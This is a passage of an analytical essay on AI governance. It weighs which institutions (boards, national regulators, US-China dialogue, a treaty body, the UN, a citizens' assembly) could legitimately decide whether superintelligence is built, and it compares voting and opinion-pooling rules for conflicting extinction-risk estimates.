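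Another possible justification is that some companies have boards with a duty to the public. Lazar and Pascal reply that a board of directors can't represent all the societies that AGI would transform, and that investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars will end up setting the agenda. Consulting the public doesn't solve this, because a company that asks for people's views on its models still chooses the questions and can ignore the answers.

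*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. It argues that the constitution makes Anthropic the one who decides, and that a very thorough document can make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. A very thorough risk report could have the same effect. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a People's AI Constitution Council to give the public a role in documents like the constitution. That would give people some influence over how AI behaves, but it wouldn't by itself let them decide whether companies build it.

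The decision to build has had more attention recently. Rost reports that the House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026, and that some prominent researchers consider it impermissible to develop it without humanity's explicit consent. In his lecture slides *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, Lazar lists "ought we build it at all?" as the first big question of AI governance, and calls it obvious but under-examined. He also warns that controlling AI's dangers creates pressure to centralise authority, which could avert the worst outcomes but badly damage liberal democracy. A government that took the decision away from the companies would therefore have to justify its own power over AI as well as its estimate of the risk.

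## Which institutions could decide for everyone

If a company has no right to decide alone whether to build a superintelligence, someone else has to decide, or the most optimistic company will go ahead. The candidates include company boards, national governments, a few leading AI states acting together, a treaty body, the United Nations and an assembly of ordinary people. By December 2026, some of them were dealing with parts of the question, such as how companies test their models, but none had formally decided whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

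### Five tests of authority

An institution with legitimate authority over a risk to all of humanity would ideally pass five tests:

1. It represents the people it could endanger.
2. Those people can remove the decision-makers.
3. The decision-makers have no special stake in the answer.
4. They can understand the evidence.
5. They can enforce the decision.

In Lazar's view, authority has to come from the people subject to a power, through democratic procedures, so those people must be represented in the decision and able to remove whoever makes it. Voters usually punish a bad decision afterwards, which they couldn't do if it caused human extinction. But building AI takes many steps, so voters could still replace a reckless government partway through.

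The third test is meant to cover only stakes that most people don't have, such as company shares or a lead over a rival state. If it covered every kind of stake, nobody would pass, since an AI catastrophe would kill the decision-makers too. In the earlier example, an interest in profit made the five developers even more likely to build the harmful AI.

An institution needs to understand the risks to decide well, and it needs enforcement power for its decisions to have any effect, though neither gives it the right to decide. For example, a majority vote among developers protects people much less if one developer ignores the result.

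It's hard for any institution to pass all five tests at once. The states that could enforce a decision have the most to gain from winning the AI race, and the companies that build AI employ many of the people who understand it best.

### Who should have a vote

A vote can't settle who is entitled to vote, because somebody would first have to decide who takes part in that vote. The political philosopher Robert Goodin discusses this problem in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A popular answer is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. But who is affected depends on what the voters choose. If they ban AI, nobody dies in an AI catastrophe, but some people miss out on a cure that AI would have found. Goodin concludes that the principle should cover everyone whom any of the possible decisions might affect,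 which for most questions means nearly the whole world.

That is the natural answer for a decision that carries a 6% risk of human extinction, because the decision could kill anyone, though it seems excessive for a law about parking.

Critics reply that being affected by a decision doesn't always entitle people to a say in it. In an example from Nozick, four men propose to the same woman. Her choice deeply affects all four, but they don't get to vote on it, because it's her life. An AI developer can't use this defence, since it is deciding about everyone's lives.

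On another view, only the people whom a decision legally binds should get a vote. An American licensing law would bind American companies, so only Americans would vote on it, even if a mistake could kill everyone in Brazil. This works well for ordinary laws, whose effects mostly stay inside a country, but it is wrong for decisions that risk extinction, which would kill people in every country.

A worldwide vote would still have problems. In the running example, AI raises the risk of dying in a catastrophe for a person with ten years left and lowers it for a person with a hundred. Equal votes wouldn't reflect that difference. Weighting votes by remaining years of life would give a baby with 80 years left eight times the vote of the person with ten, and an adult would have to cast it. People who don't exist yet would need trustees to vote for them. Even a fair vote wouldn't have everyone's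 consent, because a majority could impose the risk on people who voted against it.

Bostrom and colleagues consider a narrower electorate of only those able to carry out the project. Its practical advantage is that people can usually identify its members. But suppose two of the three actors able to go ahead want to, while almost all of the millions of other people affected think the project would do harm. Bostrom and colleagues write that it would be odd to prefer the vote of the three.

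They also point out that such a vote can favour the optimists, because people who thought the project was a bad idea may have stopped developing the ability to do it. Suppose ten organisations could once have built advanced AI, and five gave up because they estimated its risk to be above the 8.3% break-even point. The remaining five, with risk estimates of 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, would vote three to two in favour of building, whereas all ten would have voted seven to three against.

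Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. For a risk of extinction, the case for including everyone affected seems much stronger, though no existing institution can hold such a vote.

### Company boards

In November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei on CBS's *60 Minutes* who had elected him and Sam Altman. Amodei replied that no one had, and said this was one reason he supported regulation.

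A company's board has the same problem, since shareholders can usually replace its members but the rest of the public can't. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Before that, it repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. The warning was honest, but it also confirms that the board has a special stake in the decision. Boards are better at understanding the evidence, and they can stop their own company's work, though not a rival's.

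The White House accord of 29 September 2026 nevertheless relies heavily on boards. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. According to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*, it is a voluntary, one-page agreement with four layers of oversight:

1. Each company monitors its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, during training as well as after release.
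2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. A board committee, separate from management, reviews the findings.

Under the accord, each company decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The signatories did acknowledge that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

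An auditor could find that all the safeguards work as intended even if the company is building something nobody should build. The accord therefore helps with how companies build AI but leaves them to decide whether to build it.

Outside evaluation is also the first of the three steps Amodei proposed in September. He wants every leading company to give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so that the team can check whether the company keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately.

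Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that this wouldn't work without the force of government. Amodei cites bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff as a precedent, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to accept them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the company's staff earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from the company's investors. He compares the result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

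Karpf is right about the incentives, which would bias even sincere evaluators. But he's somewhat unfair to treat the plan as mere self-regulation, because in September Amodei also called on governments to require other companies to accept evaluators. Early experience somewhat supports Karpf's doubts. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but says that companies haven't given evaluators full employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

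### National governments

An elected government represents far more people than a board does, and its voters can remove it. It can also compel companies to obey. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough because one company that didn't comply could endanger the public. He wants AI companies to face binding rules, as aircraft and drug makers do.

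Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, had already proposed that the American government should be able to block the release of a dangerous model. In November, Amodei set out five principles for a wider law:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a leading model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release.
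3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every leading company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing.** Regulators could stop a model whose safety hadn't kept up with its capabilities.

An agency could extend the waiting period, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The wait is meant to give researchers time to study a new model before it helps build its successor. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard that individual states could exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

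These principles would move a good deal of power from companies to regulators. A company would still choose whether to start a project, but an agency could stop it. Suppose five developers are considering the AI that would lower humanity's chances by 2 percentage points, and one regulator decides whether anyone may build it. If the regulator's judgment is as reliable as a developer's and independent of theirs, the chance that somebody builds the AI falls from 88% to 30%.

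This works only if the regulator is independent of the companies. If it accepted the estimate of any company that applied, the chance would go back up to 88%. This is the danger of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency meant to regulate it. Capture can happen without bribery, because an agency that depends on companies for its evidence and hires their former staff may come to share their mistakes.

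Karpf thinks the industry is already shaping its own regulation. He believes Amodei is sincere, but says Amodei has consistently called for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring rivals to adopt tests that Anthropic already carries out. Such a rule could also be good for the public, but Anthropic's advantage is a good reason to have people without a stake in the company write the details. Mowshowitz asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough. He worries that any company could produce a report that satisfied the law without revealing much.

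Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, also objects in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that rules suited to companies with large legal teams would let established companies shut out new competitors. Amodei's proposal would apply only to companies at the frontier, so most small companies would be exempt. But a small company would become subject to the rules just as it caught up with the leaders, which is when they would most like to slow it down.

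Le Pogam also objects that Amodei has written pages about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. But in his June essay, Amodei proposed limiting the power to block models to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Le Pogam's concern is still valid, because a president who could stop any company's model might use that power against a company that criticised him. Courts that can quickly review the agency's decisions would reduce this danger, though judges would then need to understand the evidence too.

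American voters have some influence over whether any of this becomes law. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and that one of them, Representative Yassamin Ansari, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump calls superintelligence "almost completely good" but says it needs watching.

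But Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. Bostrom and colleagues warn that deferring to national law recreates the curse among nations. In the example, one country with five developers and one regulator has a 30% chance of producing the harmful AI. If there are five such countries and everyone's errors are independent, the chance that at least one produces it is 84%. Good national regulators protect the world much less when there are several and none can stop the others.

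### A group of leading AI states

Amodei's other two steps are meant to deal with this. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with their governments' support. They need that support partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The restriction is reasonable, since companies that agree to slow down together might be protecting their profits rather than the public. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said companies needn't wait for new legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

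In the third step, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. ABC News reports that Amodei ranks the possible agreements by difficulty:

- The easiest would ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
- A harder one would require countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body.
- Harder still would be a limit on how fast AI could improve itself.

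He compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. The analogy helps show why rivals might agree to a limit that favours neither. But a satellite can photograph a missile silo much more easily than it can detect what a company is doing with its computers.

In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that it had begun. The two governments are creating a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and Bessent expects them to exchange methods for testing models before release.

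Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026), but according to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's state news agency said Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

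A warning channel could be very useful in an emergency, but the two governments don't use it to decide who may build what. Xi's support for cooperation on safety isn't a promise to slow down. Trump said the same week that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which seems to rule out the more ambitious agreements on Amodei's list, at least for now.

If the two governments decided together, they could probably enforce the decision better than anyone else. But they represent only about a fifth of humanity, and only the Americans could vote their leader out. Both also want to win the AI race, though a joint decision would at least remove each side's fear of the other, which is one of the main reasons they are hurrying.

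### A treaty body

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) draft a much stronger agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their treaty, nobody could build a superintelligence until it was safe, which they think might take decades.

Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement governed by an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members. These two could add other powerful states, but the council is meant to stay small so that its members can change the rules quickly. States would ban large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence, but allow safer uses of AI such as self-driving cars. Anyone with more than a small cluster of AI chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

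Members would also enforce the decision against states that refused to join. They would deny these states advanced chips, and could impose sanctions or take stronger measures to disrupt an attempt to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues defend this on practical grounds. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

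A company can currently build the AI unless someone stops it. The draft treaty would ban building it until the council lifted the ban, so the ban would stay in place if nobody could agree. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, including a field of safety research with a successful record over many years, established agreement that its methods work, and a globally monitored project to build the AI.

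World leaders would still have to judge whether the conditions had been met. Suppose the council has two members, each judges as well as one of the developers in the example, and both must agree to lift the ban. They would approve the harmful AI 12% of the time, compared with 57% if either could go ahead alone, but they would approve the beneficial AI just 43% of the time. If the council grew to five members and still required unanimity, it would approve the harmful AI 0.5% of the time and the beneficial AI 12% of the time. A more representative council would therefore be more likely to keep a beneficial AI from everyone, unless it decided by majority vote. But the United States and China might refuse to join a council that could outvote them.

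Two governments, one of them unelected, would track chips, monitor researchers and decide for decades what the rest of the world could build. The obvious objection is that nobody would oversee them. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse these powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because a company that built an obedient superintelligence would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They also propose limits on the powers, shared international control and transparency.

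Their reply is convincing if somebody would otherwise build a superintelligence soon. If the technology turned out to be decades away, the world would have accepted the surveillance for much less benefit. It would help if the treaty expired after, say, ten years unless most members voted to renew it, because the council would then have to keep justifying its power.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments aren't yet willing to sign such a treaty, and suggest building up to it in stages. They also accept that a leader might suspect a secret project elsewhere and consider abandoning the agreement to build first. Two governments would then be making the worse-actor argument that five companies make now.

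### The United Nations

Nearly every state belongs to the United Nations, but it doesn't represent people equally. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with over 1.4 billion. Many of the governments that vote there don't allow free elections. The Assembly can recommend that states stop building superintelligence, but it generally can't force them to.

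The Security Council can issue binding orders and authorise force, but each of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution. The two leading AI states could therefore use the Council to restrain everyone else while blocking any resolution that would restrain them. Altman and Amodei briefed the Council on AI in September 2026, but it made no decision at the briefing.

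The effect of a veto also depends on what the Council is voting on. If AI is legal until the Council bans it, the permanent member most optimistic about AI can block the ban. If the five members judge independently, at least one would wrongly block a ban on the harmful AI 88% of the time, the same as if five developers could each build it. If AI were illegal until the Council approved it, the most pessimistic member could block approval. An institution with vetoes can therefore recreate the unilateralist's curse even though its members meet and vote together.

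### A global citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery who hear evidence, discuss it and vote. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. An assembly of 1,000 people drawn from the whole world would have about 180 members from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States.

An assembly of 1,000 people chosen at random from around the world would be the most representative of the candidate institutions. If 52% of humanity would oppose a project after hearing the evidence, a majority of the assembly would oppose it about 89% of the time. Few members would own shares in an AI company. Voters couldn't remove them, but they would hold power only briefly. Members from some countries might be afraid to disagree with their governments, so the assembly would probably need a secret ballot.

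Whoever chose the witnesses and wrote the questions would strongly influence the result. Assembly members would also struggle to judge the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants couldn't settle their differences in eight weeks, so an assembly probably couldn't work out whether AI risk is 5% or 20%.

The assembly might be much better at deciding how much risk is acceptable and what people should get in return for bearing it, since those questions depend mainly on what people value. It would need someone else to carry out its decision, because it would have no inspectors, courts or police.

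### Dividing the decision

No candidate passes all five tests:

| Candidate | Represents those affected | They can remove it | No special stake | Understands the evidence | Can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | No | No | No | Yes | Only in its own company |
| National government | Its own citizens | Its own citizens, in a democracy | No, if it is racing | With expert help | In its own territory |
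| United States and China | About a fifth of humanity | Americans only, and only their half | No | With expert help | Better than anyone else |
| Treaty body | Depends on its members | Only through governments | Depends on its members | With technical staff | If the leading states support it |
| United Nations | States, unequally by population | Only through governments | Partly | With expert help | Not against a permanent member |
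| Citizens' assembly | Yes | No, but it soon dissolves | Mostly | Partly | No |

These institutions have different enough weaknesses that several could share the work. An assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable, independent scientists could estimate the risk of a particular project, and the leading states could stop any project above the limit. None of them could approve a dangerous project alone. This arrangement would be slow, and its legitimacy would depend on the United States and China enforcing the limit against their own companies.

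Governments could also start with existing institutions. National laws could require independent tests, and the US–China channel could carry the results as well as warnings about incidents. That wouldn't give most of humanity a vote, but it would make it harder for one optimistic company to decide for everyone.

The scientists would disagree under any arrangement. Suppose the assembly accepted projects with an AI risk of up to 5%, and five equally qualified scientists estimated a project's risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The project would pass if the assembly used the median, 5%, but fail if it used the average, 17.6%. Someone would have to choose between the median and the average before seeing which result each gave.

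## How to turn conflicting estimates into one decision

Five people have to decide together whether to build the AI in the running example. They put its risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. They accept the example's other figures, so each wants to build if AI risk is below the 8.3% break-even. Whether they build depends on the rule they use:

| Rule | Figure compared with 8.3% | Decision |
|---|---|---|
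| Any one member may go ahead | 1% | Proceed |
| Simple majority | 5% | Proceed |
| Median | 5% | Proceed |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 7.7% | Proceed |
| Arithmetic mean | 17.6% | Refrain |
| Two-thirds majority | 20% | Refrain |
| Unanimity | 60% | Refrain |

Under each voting rule, the outcome depends on one member's estimate. If one supporter is enough, it depends on the lowest estimate. A simple majority needs three of the five members, so the outcome depends on the third-lowest estimate, which is also the median. A two-thirds majority needs four members, so it depends on the fourth-lowest estimate, which is 20%. Unanimity needs all five, so it depends on the highest estimate, which is 60%.

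The median and the two means are forms of opinion pooling, which combines several probability estimates into one.

### Three kinds of average

The arithmetic mean is (1 + 2 + 5 + 20 + 60)/5, or 17.6%. It makes sense if the group thinks one member is right but has no idea which. The 60% estimate then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so it contributes 12 of the 17.6 percentage points. With an AI risk of 17.6%, building would raise total risk from 12% to 20.9%.

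The mean stays above 8.3% even if the others think the member at 60% is probably wrong, as they may. Their four estimates average 7%, so the mean falls below 8.3% only if the group cuts that member's weight from 20% to less than about 2.5%. To justify that, the group would have to be almost certain that the member was mistaken.

The geometric mean uses odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

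1. The five estimates become odds of 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5.
2. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.00000407, and the fifth root of that is 0.0835.
3. Odds of 0.0835 correspond to a probability of 0.0835/1.0835, or 7.7%.

The geometric mean suits a group whose members are as likely to put the odds ten times too low as ten times too high. It also gives the same result whether members update on new evidence before pooling their estimates or the group updates afterwards. For example, if a test result is twice as likely when the AI is dangerous as when it is safe, everyone doubles their odds of danger. The geometric mean then rises to 14.3% in either order, while the arithmetic mean rises to 24.8% if the members update first and to 29.9% if the group averages first.

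If the members have seen completely different evidence, the group should add all of it together instead of using either mean. If everyone started at 10% before seeing their own evidence, the combined estimate is 2.6%. It is 35% if they all started at 5%, and 0.1% if they all started at 20%. The starting point matters so much because a member who is now at 20% has seen alarming evidence if they began at 5%, but not if they began at 20%. AI researchers share most of their evidence, so averaging is probably closer to the truth than this calculation.

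The median suits a group that expects a few wild estimates and wants to ignore them. If the member at 60% moved to 99%, the median would still be 5%. That's useful if the member has no good reason for the estimate, but not if they have noticed a real danger.

The arithmetic mean is easy to abuse, but if everyone is honest, it seems the best of the three for a risk of extinction, because nobody has good reason to be 97.5% sure that the most worried member is wrong.

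### Exaggerating to win

Under the arithmetic mean, any one of the five members can stop the project by claiming a risk above 41.7%, which alone raises the mean above 8.3%. The optimists cannot force approval in the same way. Even if the members at 1%, 2% and 5% all claimed zero risk, the mean would still be 16%.

Members can manipulate the geometric mean by exaggerating in either direction. The member who estimated 60% could stop the project by claiming 70%. An optimist could respond by claiming exactly zero, which would make the pooled risk zero even if the other four said 99%, so the group would need to set a minimum allowed estimate.

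Exaggeration doesn't work against the median or a majority vote, since a member who already wants to refrain gains nothing by sounding more alarmed. But people can still sway the result by adding members who agree with them. A sixth member who estimated 20% would raise the median to 12.5% and tie the vote. Lobbyists would also concentrate on the member at 5%, whose estimate determines the outcome.

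A compromise is to drop the highest and lowest estimates and average the rest, which gives 9%. The member at 60% then gains nothing by claiming 99%, but the member at 20% could still raise the average to 22.3% by claiming 60%, and the member at 5% could reverse the decision by claiming 2%.

Paying forecasters for accuracy can discourage exaggeration on ordinary questions. It doesn't work well for extinction, because if the pessimists were right, nobody would be alive to be paid.

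### Supermajorities and unanimity

A supermajority rule suits people who think wrongly building is worse than wrongly holding back. In the earlier example, where a harmful AI lowers humanity's chances by 2 points and a beneficial one raises them by 2, five developers deciding by simple majority would build the harmful AI 23% of the time and the beneficial one 77% of the time. Requiring two-thirds lowers these figures to 5% and 44%, and requiring unanimity lowers them to 0.5% and 12%.

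If half of all projects are harmful, the two-thirds rule beats a simple majority only if the group considers wrongly building at least 1.9 times as bad as wrongly holding back. Unanimity beats the two-thirds rule only when that ratio reaches about seven. Both mistakes leave humanity 2 points worse off, so the group needs a reason to treat wrongly building as worse. One good reason is that the group can vote again next year if it wrongly holds back. That could easily justify a ratio of two, but seven is harder to defend if other dangers are serious.

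Whoever words the motion can exploit a supermajority rule. If the five vote on whether to allow the AI, three supporters aren't enough, so nobody builds it. If they vote on whether to ban it, only two support the ban, so somebody may build it. If the vote must be unanimous, a single member can also demand money or favours in return for a vote.

### When people disagree about more than one thing

The five members disagree only about a, the risk from AI itself. Real people also disagree about r, the risk if nobody builds AI, and a group then has to choose whether to pool the inputs or the conclusions. Here are three people who all put s, the other risk that would remain, at 4%:

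| Member | Risk without AI (r) | Break-even AI risk | Estimated AI risk (a) | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7% | 3.1% | 2% | Build |
| Second | 16% | 12.5% | 10% | Build |
| Third | 6% | 2.1% | 9% | Refrain |

They vote two to one to build. But if they pooled their inputs by taking medians, they would refrain, because the median risk without AI is 7%, which gives a break-even AI risk of 3.1%, and the median AI risk is 9%. The two supporters reach the same decision from very different estimates. One thinks the world is fairly safe without AI and AI is safer still, while the other thinks both are dangerous.

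People also value outcomes differently. One person may consider a permanent dictatorship almost as bad as extinction, while another would much rather live under it than die. An obvious method is to pool everyone's probabilities, separately pool everyone's values, and then choose the option with the highest expected value for the group.

The economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that no acceptable method of this kind exists. They set three conditions:

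1. The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its values only on the members' values.
2. If all the members have the same probabilities, the group adopts them.
3. If every member prefers one option to another, the group doesn't choose the other.

A method can meet all three only by taking the group's probabilities from a single member, whatever the others believe.

In a hypothetical example, an American official and a Chinese official must choose between racing to build superintelligence and jointly banning it. Each is 90% sure that their own country would win the race. Each values a win by their own country at 10, a win by the other at −20 and a ban at 0. For each official, racing therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so both prefer it to a ban.

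If the two officials pool their probabilities separately from their values, they get the opposite answer. On average they give each country a 50% chance of winning, and the average value of either country's victory is (10 − 20)/2, or −5. The race is worth −5 to the pair, so they should choose the ban, although both would rather race. Pooling the probabilities another way wouldn't change this result, because the value is −5 whoever wins.

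The philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. The officials agree only because their disagreements about facts and values cancel out. They can't both be right about who would win, and the one who is wrong would oppose the race if they learned the truth. Mongin argued that a group has much less reason to respect such an agreement than one based on shared beliefs. If he is right, a group can sometimes break the third condition, and the two officials should choose the ban.

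AI companies could easily reach this kind of agreement. Five developers might vote unanimously to race because each expects to finish first, but at least four of them would be wrong. One way to detect the problem is to ask each party whether they would still agree if the others' beliefs were true. The earlier proposal for compulsory outside tests seems to pass this check, because the party that puts AI risk at 1% would have even more reason to support the tests if the true risk were 60%.

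### How far real estimates diverge

A 2023 survey of AI researchers produced results close to the running example. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, compared with 5% and 17.6% for the five people here. At a break-even of 8.3%, the median would favour building and the mean would favour refraining.

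The result of a vote would also depend on the majority required. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. If those researchers voted against building such AI and the rest voted in favor, the proposal would get 62%, enough for a simple majority but not for two-thirds.

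Discussion hasn't narrowed the gap much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment, the 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in the field, while all 11 worried participants were experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate still finished at 0.12% and the worried group's at 20%. The arithmetic mean of those is 10.1%, above the example's break-even, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%, far below it. At the start, the same calculations gave 12.6% and 1.8%, so eight weeks of work didn't change the decision under either rule.

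The discussion may have caused less of the change in the medians than it seems. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. Both groups found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is probably because people see such changes as a sign of new evidence, but deference to friends could also explain it, in which case the estimates within a group would be less independent than they look.

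The groups disagreed less than you would expect from their headline figures. Both thought AI that outperforms people at almost all economically relevant thinking would probably arrive by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried). Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI (including extinction, a collapse in population and very low well-being) at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. They differed mainly about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Decision-makers who considered the next thousand years would therefore have much less disagreement to resolve than those who considered the next century, though few people would trust a forecast that far ahead.

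The institute has since set up a larger, continuing panel that collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The median expert expected AI to use 7% of American electricity and to assist in 18% of American working hours by 2030. These forecasts can be checked within a few years, so a group could eventually give more weight to the experts who had been right. But someone who accurately forecasts electricity use may have no special insight into the risk of extinction.

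The panel's eighth round, in 2026, also included superforecasters and members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. For the first time, the institute repeated a question from the first round, held in the summer of 2025, about how AI would affect human society by 2040. Repeating a question can show whether forecasters' estimates converge as AI develops.

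In the ninth round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, participants estimated the chance that a catastrophe from any source would kill more than 10% of the world's population, and the chance that AI would directly cause such a catastrophe. These estimates are close to what a group needs to judge net risk, but neither question covers how high the risk would be if nobody built AI, which the group would need to know to calculate a break-even point.

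### Members of the public

No citizens' assembly or deliberative poll seems to have voted on whether to build superintelligence. Kestin and Soares studied a public event at Harvard University in March 2026, which was much more limited. Soares, MIRI's president, spoke for about 13 minutes on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

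Of about 180 people who came to the event, 89 answered the same questions before and after it. They estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed AI largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. People with different levels of knowledge had given similar estimates before the event, but the discussion created a disagreement, and those who knew less tended to give higher estimates afterwards.

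These results are very little evidence of what the public would decide, because the audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and one of the study's two authors was the speaker trying to persuade them. They do suggest that an hour with one speaker can change inexperienced people's views a lot. An assembly's organisers would need to give opposing experts equal time, or their choice of speaker could decide the vote.

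### Who has to prove what

Some researchers think a group shouldn't try to agree on a single probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that our uncertainty about AI comes much more from ignorance than from randomness. It gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which the paper calls "belief", and at most 4/6, which it calls "plausibility".

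Suppose the belief in an AI catastrophe is 2%, the plausibility is 30%, and the break-even probability lies between them. Opponents can't prove that the AI is too dangerous, because 2% is below the break-even, and the developer can't prove that it is safe enough, because 30% is above it. Using a range avoids false precision, but the group must still decide who bears the burden of proof, meaning which side loses if neither can prove its case.

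When any one company may build, opponents have to persuade every company not to. Under a unanimity rule, the developer has to persuade everyone else. Neither side bears the burden of persuasion when the group averages its estimates, because it compares the pooled figure with 8.3%.

### Scientific consensus and public support

In October 2025, researchers, public figures and others published a statement that puts the burden of proof on developers. Tens of thousands of people have signed it. Scher and colleagues report that it would forbid anyone to develop superintelligence without a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and stay in control, and without "strong public buy-in" as well.

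The two conditions sensibly leave scientists to judge the facts and the public to judge whether it wants the result. Neither group has to put a number on the risk, and neither can approve the project alone. If the five people in the example were the scientists, the statement would clearly forbid building, because estimates from 1% to 60% aren't a consensus.

Requiring approval from a second group can protect people better than requiring a larger majority in one group. Suppose five scientists and five members of the public each take a majority vote, and all ten judge as well as the developers in the earlier example. The two groups would both approve the harmful AI 5% of the time, the same as a two-thirds majority of one group. They would both approve the beneficial AI 60% of the time, compared with 44% for the two-thirds majority. The two votes do better because they use ten independent judgments.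 Much of the advantage would disappear if the members of the public repeated what the scientists had told them.

The first condition leaves out the risk of not building. If war and pandemics carried a 50% risk, and an AI cut this to 4% but carried a 10% risk of its own, building it would reduce the total risk to 13.6%. Everyone might then want to build it, but the statement would forbid it because scientists could hardly agree that it was safe. The statement's supporters could reply that scientists should wait until they can make AI safer, which is a good answer unless the other dangers are urgent.

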